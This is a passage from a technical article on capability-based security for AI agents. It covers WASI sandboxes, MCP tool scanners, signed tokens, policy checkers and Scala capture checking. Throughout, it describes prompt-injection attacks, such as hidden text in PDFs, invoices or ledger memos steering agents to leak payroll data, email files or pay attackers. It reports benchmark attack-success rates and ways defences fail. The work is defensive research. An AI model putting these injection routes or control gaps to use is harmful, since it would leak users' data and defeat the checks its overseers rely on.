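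| 0.3 (Preview 3) | typed imports and handles, with network access set for the whole component | stable and current |

According to WASI's *Releases*, Wasmtime runs 0.3 components by default from version 46, while most tools that compile programs for WASI still target 0.2. There is no WASI 1.0, and the standards group has not yet defined the last two phases a proposal must pass through. The component model also has no stable, formally specified version 1.0 yet, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0*.

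### One invoice, from grant to system call

Suppose the invoice assistant's file tool is a component that runs on Wasmtime. The invoices are in `/home/ana/invoices`, and the payroll is in `/home/ana/payroll`.

1. Before the model reads anything, the host opens the invoice folder with the user's authority. It adds the open folder to the component's list of preopened directories under the name `/invoices` and marks it read-only. In Wasmtime's *filesystem.rs*, the source file that handles such grants, the list is empty by default.
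2. The host supplies the filesystem import and starts the component. It grants no network access.
3. The model emits a tool call with the file name `march/acme.txt`, and the host passes this string to the component.
4. The component calls `get-directories`. In the 0.2.0 interface, which Searchfox reproduces, this function returns a list of pairs, each with a directory handle and a path. Here the list has one pair.
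5. The component calls `open-at` on that handle, with the path `march/acme.txt` and a request to read.
6. The runtime finds the open folder behind the handle, compares the request with the read-only mark, and looks up the path below the folder. On Linux, a runtime can leave the lookup to the kernel with the system call `openat2`, which has a flag that rejects any path leading out of the starting directory, whether through `..`, an absolute path or a symbolic link.
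7. The kernel returns a file descriptor to the host, which keeps it and gives the component a handle to the file. The component reads the text through that handle and returns it, and the host adds it to the conversation.

If an injected instruction leads the model to request `../payroll/march.txt`, step 6 fails. Requests for the payroll file by its full path and requests to overwrite an invoice also fail. The model still supplies a name, as the user of `cp` does, but the name can only refer to a file inside a folder that the host chose.

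Step 6 is ordinary host code and can contain mistakes. Miggo's *CVE-2026-47261* describes one in Wasmtime's WASI library. A host could allow a component to change a directory, for example by adding files, but only to read the files in it. If the component opened a file for reading with the flag that truncates it, the library requested write access from the operating system, but its own permission check did not count this as writing. The component could therefore empty a file it was only allowed to read. The fix was one line. Wasmtime's command-line program was unaffected because it always granted full access to files.

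An invoice alone could have triggered this bug only if the tool let the model choose the flags. Otherwise, an attack required a malicious or compromised component, which the sandbox is supposed to contain. Wasmtime's current code has a single setting for each preopened directory, read-only or read-write, so a host can no longer request the combination of settings that caused the bug.

### Agent tools in WebAssembly

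Many hosts connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, and the host forwards the model's calls to the server.

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents a runtime that lets agents use WebAssembly components as MCP tools. Wassette reads a component's typed interface and turns its functions into tool definitions. An agent can fetch a component from an online registry during a task and run it on Wasmtime. A new component starts without access to system resources, and the user can grant permissions interactively. According to Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*, the runtime has controls over file paths and network endpoints and supports cryptographic signatures on components.

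Fetching unknown code in the middle of a task carries less risk here because the code has no authority until someone grants it some. A signature can show who published a component, but not that the component needs the folder it requests. Microsoft compares the sandbox to those of modern browser engines, but the comparison is based on the underlying technology, not on a test with agents. According to the project's introduction, as reproduced in MCP Directory's *wassette*, the software is in early development and "not production ready yet". GitPedia's *Wassette*, updated in June 2026, lists version 0.4.0 of February 2026 as the latest release.

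*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, now called SandScope, that uses WASI to examine tools before anyone adopts them. The scanner plants unique marker strings in environment variables, files and tool-call arguments, runs the tool, and searches for the markers in whatever the tool returns to the model. If a tool is available as WebAssembly, or a small adapter can connect it, the scanner runs it under WASI with selected environment variables, one preopened directory and, by default, no network access. It runs other tools as normal programs and records their MCP messages.

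In a test on 30 small programs with known behaviour, the scanner flagged 16 of the 18 it should have flagged and raised no false alarms on the other 12. The two it missed imitated malware contacting its controller. The scanner recognises a marker that a tool has broken up with separators or put into a simple encoding such as base64 or hexadecimal, but not one that the tool has encrypted, compressed or paraphrased, so a clean result doesn't prove that a tool leaks nothing.

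Real servers were harder to run. Tan and colleagues prepared 91 of 100 popular MCP repositories for scanning, but only 35 completed a basic scan. Of the other 56, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and six failed or timed out during calls. In a more thorough scan, 33 of the 35 ran again, and 12 returned at least one marker to the model. One server's tool for inspecting the environment returned a marker that stood in for a secret in an environment variable. Another server only repeated the scanner's own argument in an error message, which is why Tan and colleagues don't count these findings as vulnerabilities.

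The scan also shows a limit of sandboxing in general. WASI controls what a tool can read, but the tool's output goes to the model, which may pass it to a different tool. A secret that the host grants to a sandboxed tool can therefore leave the sandbox in the tool's normal output.

### Broad folders, powerful host functions and native servers

The host determines how much a preopened directory exposes. Wasmtime's read-only setting still lets a component read every file reachable below the directory. If a developer preopens `/home/ana` because the tool might need a file there, the tool can also read the payroll and any saved passwords in it. Because the tool holds a valid capability for those files, the sandbox is working as specified even though it protects little that the user cares about.

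Grants can also interact. A host may map one folder to `/` and another to `/lib`, even though the first folder already contains a `lib` subfolder. *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence* demonstrates that a program can then reach two different files under what looks like the same path, depending on whether it opens `/lib/marker.txt` directly or goes through `/` first. The program gains no access beyond the two folders, but a tool that checks a file through one route and reads it through the other may check the wrong file.

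Host functions can undo the sandbox more thoroughly. WASI has no interface for starting another program, so a developer who wants to put a build tool into a component may add an import such as `run(command)`, which passes a string to the user's shell. The component still has no direct access to the disk, and a list of its WASI imports would look harmless, but it has the authority of the user's whole account because the host runs any command it receives. A function that sends any database query under the user's login has the same fault on a smaller scale. In both cases the host uses its own authority on the component's behalf, as the compiler in Hardy's story did when a user gave it the name of the billing file. The host could instead offer a function that runs one fixed build on one folder.

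Most tools do not run in a WASI sandbox. Of the 91 servers that Tan and colleagues prepared, 54 were npm packages for JavaScript and 24 were Python programs, and the scanner ran such servers mainly as normal processes, without WASI's containment. Tan and colleagues recommend an operating-system sandbox such as Docker or Bubblewrap for untrusted servers. They also recovered descriptions of 1,127 tools from 71 of the repositories. According to these descriptions, 500 tools could access a network, 204 could access files, 94 handled credentials and 62 could run a shell or start other programs. Four of the 33 servers in the thorough pass showed signs of network activity that was missing from their tools' descriptions.

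A native server runs with the user's ambient authority unless someone restricts it separately, and sandboxing one tool doesn't restrict the others. If the office confines the invoice reader to one read-only folder but adds a native mail server that accepts any recipient, an injected instruction can still make the agent mail the invoices to a stranger, because their text is already in the conversation.

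## How a model that emits text can hold a capability, and who chooses the grant

A WASI component can hold a handle because the runtime keeps the real reference in a table that the component cannot write to. A language model has nothing comparable, because it handles only text, and anyone can copy a string or guess a short one. If a host puts a web service's secret key into the model's context, an injected instruction can make the model email the key to a stranger, who can then use it.

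A host can avoid this by keeping the capability and giving the model a label that doesn't work anywhere else. It can also issue an unforgeable string and check who presents it.

### An index into the host's table

In the first design the host keeps a separate table for each agent. The invoice assistant and a second agent that researches suppliers might have these:

```
Agent A (invoices)              Agent B (suppliers)
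1  read the invoice folder      1  fetch pages from one supplier's site
2  add numbers                  2  save a note
3  mail the accountant once
```

To send the total, A's model emits a call such as `use(3, "Total: 4,210.00")`. The host runs both models, so it can identify which conversation the call came from. It looks up entry 3 in A's table, finds the mail object and passes it the text. If the table has no entry for the number, the call fails. File descriptors work the same way, as did the numbered capability lists in Dennis and Van Horn's design.

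The numbers don't need to be secret. Someone who finds a 3 in a log learns almost nothing, and A's model gains nothing by guessing, because every number that works refers to something A already holds. If A's model tells B to use 3, B's call fails, and if it tells B to use 1, B fetches a web page instead of an invoice. To share the folder, A has to ask the host to add an entry to B's table, and the host can refuse or add a weaker entry.

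The host must take the agent's identity from the conversation that produced the call, never from a name the model wrote. It should also avoid reusing a number within a conversation. If 3 first referred to the accountant's mail and the host later assigns it to something else, the model might still use 3 for the mail and reach the new object instead.

A handle can also stand for data. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, an architecture published by the network company Cloudflare, describes a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Trusted code checks the result, stores it and gives the model an opaque identifier. The posting tool accepts only this identifier and sends the stored result (a status and some numeric totals) to one fixed channel. The model can't attach the identifier to other content. The identifier plays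 the role of the sealed invoice total in the E example, since a model can't hold a sealed box.

### A signed token

A table works only if the host makes the final call. A tool on another machine can't look into it, so some systems put the grant into the string. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system of this kind for MCP tools. A call passes through four steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill, from a fixed list.
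2. A policy engine applies seven conditions. The tool must be in the catalogue, the policy must allow it for that intent, and sensitive arguments must come from an acceptable source. The agent must not be in quarantine, and its trust score must be high enough. It must already hold any tokens that the tool requires, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination.
3. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent, with an expiry time and a number of calls. Changing any field invalidates the signature.
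4. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the signature, checks that the token is unexpired, unrevoked and not used up, and compares it with the request and with the agent that presents it.

In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer. The agent must first have obtained a token for looking up the balance. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session, but only for the same action and resource and without adding time or calls.

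If a second agent copies the whole token, the signature is still valid, so the gateway has to reject the call because the wrong agent presented it. This works only if the gateway can identify agents by something other than the text they send. Suresh and Gao assume a trustworthy transport that does this. Silverlock ties the credential to a cryptographic key that the host holds and the model never receives, so a stolen token is useless without the key. DPoP, the web standard he cites for this, covers a request's method and address but not its body or the tool's arguments, so the host has to keep the request unchanged between approving it and sending it.

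| Event | Number in the host's table | Token tied to an agent and session | Ordinary secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text appears in a log or an email | useless to the reader | useless to the reader | the reader can use it |
| The text reaches another agent | means that agent's own entry, or nothing | the gateway rejects it | works |
| An injection tells the rightful agent to use it | works | works until it expires or runs out | works |
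| A remote tool must check it alone | impossible | possible for the signature, but not for revocation or remaining calls | possible |

An injection usually takes the form shown in the third row, where neither design helps by itself. An AgentCap model doesn't need to hold a token beforehand, because it can request one with each call. The protection comes from the policy engine, which checks each call much like an access list. Its most useful check is on where the arguments come from. If an injected bank record tells the model to pay an attacker, the declared intent is allowed and the balance token is present, but the engine refuses the call because the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content.

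Suresh and Gao tested this on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks with prompt injections in the data an agent reads. They wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze it before the runs.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, before → after | User's task done under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949 attacks), GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
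| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent (1,054 attacks), GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without attacks, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds. Each figure comes from a single run, and the people who wrote the policies knew the tasks in advance, which would not be possible in an office with new requests every day. Some of the remaining attacks only aimed to change the model's written answer, which no check on tools can stop. Others used an argument not marked as sensitive in the policy, or a data field not marked as untrusted.

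The trust score can also work against the user. It starts at 0.8, each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal call closes one percent of the gap to 1. The bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money. An injection that causes one refused call lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56 and blocks legitimate payments for roughly the next 80 normal calls.

### A hidden tool is not a withheld one

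Many hosts restrict an agent by leaving tools out of the list they show the model. This removes authority only if the host rejects calls to unlisted tools. If the host runs any call whose name it recognises, the hidden tool still works. The model may produce a common name such as `send_email` from its training, and an injection can supply the exact name and format.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that change while they run, for instance by loading new instructions, writing their own tools or starting child processes. The runtime stores each process's capabilities separately from the list of tools the model sees. Knowing a tool's name, a file path or an object's identifier gives the agent no authority. Adding tools to the list does not expand the agent's authority over existing resources or the limits the host set for the task.

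The runtime admits an operation `r` by a process `p` only if every part of this rule holds:

```
admit(p, r) = live(p)              the process is running
          and cap(p, r)            it holds a capability for r
          and ceiling(p, r)        r is within the task's limits
          and policyOrHuman(p, r)  a fixed rule or a person allows it
          and budget(p, r)         enough of its quota is left
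          and primitive(r)         r goes through a checked function
```

Approval, capability and task limit can't substitute for one another. If a person approves an email to the stranger but the process has no capability to send it, the email fails. Likewise, a broad capability doesn't let the process exceed a narrow task limit. When data would leave the agent's environment, a second rule applies to the sink, the channel through which the data would leave. The host decides how far to trust each sink and labels data by sensitivity and origin, and the model can't change the trust levels or the labels.

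Zhang builds the runtime around four invariants:

- New tools, child processes and restored checkpoints bring no authority over existing resources.
- Every call to an outside service passes the admission rule, and also the sink rule if data leaves.
- The runtime records what it is about to do before it first contacts the service.
- After a crash, it does not repeat a call that may already have taken effect.

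The last two matter for payments, since a host that crashes after sending money and then retries may pay twice.

The first tests used scripts in place of a model. In 33 tasks the scripts attempted permitted and forbidden effects on files, shells, Git repositories and other resources. All 33 tasks succeeded and passed their safety checks. The runtime carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and denied none of the 119 permitted attempts. Zhang also built three simpler hosts for comparison, and each passed the safety checks in 13 tasks, but Zhang had deliberately left out the parts under test.

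Switching off one part at a time is more informative. One unauthorised effect got through without the rule that a forked process gets reduced authority, and two got through without separate namespaces. None got through without approval at the checked functions, so this suite gives no evidence that approval adds safety.

A real model then completed 42 runs. Twelve of them covered repository maintenance, refunds in a customer portal, research and data analysis, and some of these included injected instructions. All twelve were safe and successful, but the sample is small. A system that failed in one run out of five would still produce twelve clean runs about 7 percent of the time.

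The other 30 runs compared a short tool list with the full one, under the same authority. The model reached the correct result in all 30. The short list reduced the average prompt text from about 104,000 to 71,000 tokens but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6. In this runtime, hiding tools changes how much text and how many calls the agent uses, but not what it is allowed to do.

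Zhang lists several limits of Agent libOS. It runs as an ordinary Python process and is not an operating-system sandbox, so it does not confine the native MCP servers it starts. One read-only Git check runs before the usual admission rule. The runtime also can't compensate for an overly broad grant, so the outcome depends on who chose the grant and how well they chose it.

### A template for each kind of task

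In the simplest arrangement, an administrator chooses the grant. Under Silverlock's model, the administrator writes a template for each kind of task. At the start of each run, the host intersects that template with the authority of the person or system that started the run and with the resource owner's rules. The result is the most authority the agent can have during the run. The agent may ask for less, but anything more requires a newly authorised task.

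The grant can also shrink during a task. The nightly finance job starts with access to the processor's report, two ledgers, a support desk for exceptions and the finance channel. The report is confidential, so when it arrives, the host withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has blocked access to the processor and the support desk. If the model then follows an instruction in a ledger memo to attach the account history to a support case, the call fails, although the original grant allowed it.

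Templates become outdated, so the architecture includes a review. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it. If the same refusal keeps blocking legitimate work, the system proposes adding the missing permission. A person decides on each proposal, and any change applies only to later runs. Automatic approval would be dangerous because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

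This design has a worked example but no measurements. It also assumes that each run uses one person's authority. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use the same agent in a shared channel. If the agent answers Bob using a document it read for Alice, it leaks the figures. Limiting the agent to what both may see makes it much less useful. Silverlock says he does not know of a widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end.

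### The user picks the file

For an unforeseen request, the user can choose the grant by choosing the object. Capsicum's file dialogue, the powerbox, already works this way for ordinary programs. Security researchers call the general idea user-driven access control, because the user's normal action in the interface also grants permission.

For an agent, the model would request "a folder of invoices", and the host would open a chooser. When Ana selects `/home/ana/invoices`, the host opens that folder read-only, adds it to the agent's table as entry 1 and tells the model that entry 1 is the folder she picked. The model has no access to the rest of the disk and never writes a path that the host has to trust. Ana only has to choose a folder, which she can do better than judge whether a program should have file access. She can pick the accountant from her address book in the same way.

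The host has to write the chooser's text. If the model can supply the caption, an injection can make the caption read "Choose your password file to verify your identity". The displayed names can also mislead, for example if a stranger is in the address book as "Accountant (new)". Ana may also pick her whole home folder to save time. The method needs a user who is present and knows which object the task requires, so it doesn't suit a job that runs at night or a search through thousands of documents.

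### A model drafts the grant and fixed code checks it

A model could turn the user's request into a narrow grant without asking the user each time, but the prompt injections that could mislead the agent could mislead this model too. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which a language model drafts short-lived grants, called leases, and ordinary code accepts or rejects them. The model is outside the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

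Suppose a user selects two PDF files and asks the agent to extract their tables and open one issue in the repository `org/proj`. The system labels all text by where it came from and lets each source fill only certain fields of a lease:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user | the goal, selected files, destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | the procedure |
| Tool descriptions | the form of the call |
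| Files and tool results | observed values, such as the contents of tables |

The drafting model proposes a lease for one issue in `org/proj` and points to where that name occurs in the user's request. The checker confirms that the name is there and that the lease stays within what the user authorised. If hidden text in a PDF gets the model to propose `attacker/repo`, that name does not occur in the user's request, so the checker rejects the lease before anything happens.

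Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe events. In another replay, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied (94 percent), so nearly all of the protection depends on correct source labels. Messages that include somebody else's document, pasted in by the user, are a hard case, and the prototype doesn't let such text fill any field that carries authority.

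A replay tests the checker on recorded events, and nobody in it tries to get around the labels. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work both attacks on the labelling and the drafting model and measurements of how often attacks on a running agent succeed. By design, a misled drafting model can't add a destination the user never gave, but it can still choose the wrong one from those the user gave. If Ana names both her accountant and an outside auditor in her request, an injection may get the payroll summary sent to the auditor, and the lease would pass.

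### Only the tools for the next step

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), a planning algorithm chooses the grant again at every step. For each tool, someone writes down which facts it needs and produces, how risky it is and which authorisation it requires. The algorithm searches for a chain of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, penalising risky tools, and offers the model only the next tool in the chain. If the task is to reply to Dana's email, the model first sees the search tool, then the reading tool, then the drafting tool. It sees the sending tool only after the state contains the fact `recipient_confirmed`.

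This looks like the tool hiding that Agent libOS treats as a mere convenience, but Iyer and Babu explicitly assume that the host rejects every call to a tool outside the current list. The list is the grant only because the host enforces this rule, so the method provides no protection without it.

The RiskGate benchmark has 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent is authorised to use it. Each of these 80 tasks is tested with three injections, for a total of 240 attacks. The first agent tested was a fixed program that obeyed every injection it could.

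| Tools the agent can call | Risky tools on offer per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| all of them | 26 | 100% |
| the ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| those whose preconditions hold | 1.51 | 75% |
| the next tool in a chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| the next tool in a chain, with authorisation | 0.18 | 0% |

The last method still completed every task. Seven commercial and open models had the same results, 25 and 0 percent, under the two chain methods. This agreement is weak evidence about the models, because the 25 percent comes from the quarter of the 80 tasks that contain a risky shortcut, and no model can call a tool that the host refuses to run. The keyword method removed about 90 percent of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, which shows how much risk can remain with a short tool list.

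When the attacker could forge an authorisation fact, the success rate returned to 25 percent. Some of the facts in the benchmark also don't establish what their names suggest. For example, the tool that reads an email also establishes `deletion_approved` for it, so the agent can meet the approval requirement without anyone approving the deletion. Once the sending tool is available, the method does not check the recipient.

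### When nobody can list what the task needs

Each of these methods needs something fixed in advance, whether a template, a selected file, a named destination or a goal that a planner can search for. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, question whether an agent's task provides this. A phone app has a developer who knows what the app does and can list its permissions, and others can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed program and no such developer, only a request in ordinary language that may be vague or change.

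They give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for software projects, that the work is done. This task has a clear least grant, which lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The host could clear the conversation and work out a new grant, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. Or it could adjust the grant while the conversation contains text from strangers, who could then influence the grant. A good summary may also need to cover a second issue that the first depends on, and the agent learns of that dependency only from the page.

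The objection is right that nobody can compute the smallest sufficient grant before such a task begins, but the host can still grant less than everything. For the summary, it can let the agent read every issue in the project and write nothing. This is more access than the task turns out to need, but an injected instruction still can't close an issue or send mail. An upper limit only has to exclude what the task plainly doesn't involve, and a user can often identify that even when the request is vague. Christodorescu and colleagues themselves consider least-privilege access control a necessary defence to be combined with others, and treat writing the policy as an open research problem.

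Choosing when to draft the grant is harder. If the model drafts it from the user's request alone, before reading anything else, an attacker can't influence it, but the model has to guess what the task will require. Suresh and Gao compared their hand-written AgentCap policies with those of Progent, which the same model generates at run time. With GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 68.0 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks and 59.6 percent under attack, compared with 78.4 and 74.9 percent under AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the argument values that the model had expected. A model that drafts the grant after reading the documents would guess better, but whoever wrote the documents could then influence the draft.

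Suppose Ana writes "pay the attached invoice", and the account number is only in the PDF. AgentCap would refuse the payment if its policy protects the recipient, because the number comes solely from untrusted content, and IntentCap's checker would find no account in Ana's own words. Neither would distinguish an honest invoice from a forged one. If the host asks Ana to confirm the number and she does, she has authorized the payment, but she may have read the number from the same forged PDF. A list of known suppliers' accounts would catch the forgery, but it would also block the first payment to every new supplier until someone had checked the account another way.

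## Agents that write code in a capability-safe language

Checking tool calls one at a time can miss a leak that takes two calls. An agent that is allowed to read the payroll and to send mail could email out everyone's salary, even though each call is permitted. A sandbox doesn't help, because both calls stay inside it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The model writes its steps as a program in Scala, and TACIT checks the whole program before any of it runs.

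TACIT is an MCP server that receives Scala code from the model in a tool call and passes it to the Scala compiler. If the code type-checks, TACIT runs it and returns the output. Otherwise, the model receives the compiler's error message and can try again. The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through a library that TACIT loads beforehand.

Any agent that supports MCP can connect to TACIT without modification, but most agents also have their own file and shell tools, which bypass the compiler. The project's GitHub page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, therefore recommends disabling those tools.

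### What a capture set records

In E, encapsulation hides the references that a function holds. A host that receives a function from an agent can't tell from the outside whether it will write to a file. Scala's capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala 3 compiler, makes these references visible in the function's type. It adds a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value may use:

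```
(s: String) => f.write(s)     has type    String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.trim         has type    String -> String
```

The function that writes to the file `f` has the capture set `{f}` in its type and returns `Unit`, meaning nothing of interest. The function that trims spaces from a text has no capture set, so it is pure, meaning it holds no capabilities. The double arrow in the type `String => Unit` allows any capabilities.

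A capture set is an upper limit, so a function with `{f}` in its type might never write to `f`. The sets also follow chains of references, so if a logger writes to `f`, a function that uses the logger counts as a user of `f` too. The compiler accepts a function with a smaller set where the type allows a larger one, but not the reverse. It infers most sets, and programmers write them mainly in library signatures.

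Scala can also allow global capabilities, which E has to forbid. A function that prints to a global console has the console in its capture set, so it doesn't count as pure. With global capabilities, programmers don't have to pass every capability down through every function call.

*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same types for agents whose code fills a hole in an existing program. The code can use only the capabilities in scope at that hole.

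### Two programs the compiler rejects

TACIT's library grants file access for the duration of a block of code. Here an agent tries to keep the access for longer:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/home/ana/invoices"): fs =>
    () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
later()
```

`requestFileSystem` creates a capability for the invoice folder, calls it `fs`, runs the indented block and then ends the access. The block doesn't read the file. It returns a function that would read the file later, after the access has ended. The compiler rejects the program in three steps:

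1. The returned function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
2. `requestFileSystem` returns whatever its block returns, so this type must also be valid outside the block.
3. `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the type isn't valid there.

The compiler would accept the block if it read the file and returned the text, because a string is data and not a capability. In one benchmark run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block, and the compiler rejected the code because file handles are capabilities. A caretaker could also stop the late read, but only at run time, when the program attempted it.

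The types track which capability the code uses but not which path it requests, so at run time the library has to reject any request for a file outside the invoice folder. This part of the protection depends on ordinary library code, like the path lookup in Wasmtime.

The other program comes from an agent's run and is shortened here. It tries to write classified text to a file:

```
val outFile = access("secrets/docs/security-recs.txt")
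classifiedRecs.map { content => outFile.write(content) }
```

`classifiedRecs` wraps text from a classified file. The wrapper's `map` method applies only pure functions to the text. The agent's function uses `outFile`, so its type is `String ->{outFile} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports that `outFile` cannot flow into the empty capture set.

The output file was also in the secrets folder, so this write may have been harmless, but the purity rule applies regardless of where the data would go. The library has a separate function for such writes, `writeClassified`, which takes the text in its wrapper and, at run time, blocks writes outside the classified folders.

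### The three properties and safe mode

These rejections are only worth something if the agent can't get around them by rewriting the program. Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language:

- Capability safety: a program cannot forge a capability, or use one without its type showing this.
- Capability completeness: every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, except for effects that the runtime can contain.
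- Local purity: a type can restrict a particular piece of code to certain capabilities, or to none.

Without capability safety, the agent could relabel its writing function as a pure one and pass it to `map`. Without capability completeness, printing might need no capability, and the agent could then print the secret. In TACIT both `println` and `requestFileSystem` require a capability, so a function passed to `map` can neither print nor open a file system. Without local purity, `map` could not require a pure function. Odersky and colleagues think local purity is not achievable in languages such as E and Joe-E, which enforce capabilities without listing them in types.

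Ordinary Scala is not capability-safe, because programmers can override its type checks. Safe mode is a subset of the language for untrusted code, with six restrictions:

1. no unchecked type casts or pattern matches
2. nothing from the compiler's `caps.unsafe` module
3. no `@unchecked` annotations, which silence the compiler
4. no reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call code by name
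5. capture checking switched on, with every change to mutable data tracked and every possible null value visible in the types
6. global objects and functions only if they are themselves implemented safely

The rule on mutable data closes a leak that needs no file or network:

```
var copy = ""
secret.map { s => copy = s }
println(copy)
```

The function inside `map` only assigns a variable, but the next line would print the secret. Safe mode therefore has to treat the assignment as an effect.

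Libraries sometimes need unsafe features for harmless purposes, such as caching earlier results. Their programmers can mark a module that uses these features `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then exempts it from the restrictions. Whoever adds the mark has to make sure that the module is actually safe.

Safe mode allows exceptions because dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one almost anywhere. An exception's error message could contain classified text, so TACIT catches exceptions with Scala's standard class `Try`, which turns them into ordinary values that can stay in the wrapper.

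According to its project page in March 2026, TACIT did not yet use the compiler's safe mode but searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. lampepfl planned to switch to safe mode. A pattern search misses unsafe code that nobody has thought to forbid. For example, a developer who adds a database function to TACIT's library also has to forbid the Java classes that access the database directly.

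### Working with text the agent cannot read

Whoever configures TACIT lists the classified folders, and the library returns the contents of files in them only in a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper resembles the sealed box from E, except that the agent can transform the contents with pure functions. The result is always another `Classified` value. Opening one requires a separate capability, which the agent doesn't have.

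TACIT treats the cloud model as untrusted, and Odersky and colleagues allow for the possibility that it cooperates fully with an attacker. The model must never receive the classified text, but the user may want to read it, so TACIT has two output channels. The normal channel goes back into the model's context, and the secure channel goes only to the user's terminal. Both carry the same text for ordinary data. If the agent prints a `Classified` value, the user sees the contents and the model receives `Classified(****)`.

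Pure functions can trim or count text, but they can't summarise a contract. For this the library offers a second language model, which the user trusts with the contents, for instance because it runs on the user's own machine:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
    val doc = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
    chat("Summarize:", doc)
}
println(summary)
```

`chat` sends the contract to the trusted model and returns the summary in a `Classified` wrapper. Ana reads the summary on her terminal, while the agent sees only asterisks. If she asks how long the summary is, the agent can apply a pure function that counts the characters, and again only Ana sees the answer. The file access ended with the block, but the wrapped summary is still available.

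The trusted model has no tools. The types ensure that the agent passes it no capabilities, but whoever sets up the service has to make sure that it keeps nothing from earlier requests. Only the trusted model reads the contract, so an instruction injected there can make the summary misleading but can't reach the agent that holds the capabilities.

The drawback of this protection is that the agent can't see the data its code processes. If an error in the payroll requires an email to the tax office, the agent won't notice the error, and the pure function that could detect it can't send the email.

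Unclassified text, such as web pages and tool outputs, still enters the agent's context and can mislead it. TACIT then ensures only that the code the agent writes in response type-checks.

### Attacks with and without the wrapper

Odersky and colleagues built a test around a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injections each. Some injections were disguised as system messages, some described the secrets as only test data, and some contained finished Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 tasks, the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. There were 131 trials for each model and mode. In the unprotected mode, the secrets were plain strings.

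| Share of trials without a leak | With `Classified` | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hostile users (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all trials | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, hostile users (11) | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all trials | 100% | 91.6% |

The totals make the unprotected models look safer against hostile users than they were, because most of the trials were injections. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 tasks with hostile users.

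The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design. The test checked the agent's output for secrets, and an agent that has never received a secret can't repeat it, whatever an attacker writes. The 262 protected trials therefore mainly confirm that the implementation kept the text wrapped. The attacks targeted the model and didn't test for faults in the compiler, where an attacker who knew the system would look. The system also wraps only the files in the listed folders, so a password stored elsewhere would be an ordinary string.

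The wrapper did not reduce the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without it. Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may come from the test setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also ported AgentDojo to TACIT and compared the results with published figures for CaMeL, a system that runs the agent's plan in its own Python interpreter and tracks where data came from. Of 963 attacks per model, none succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded against o4-mini-high. In that case, the user wanted to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had added a recommendation for a different hotel to the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the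 reviews, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack.

| User tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
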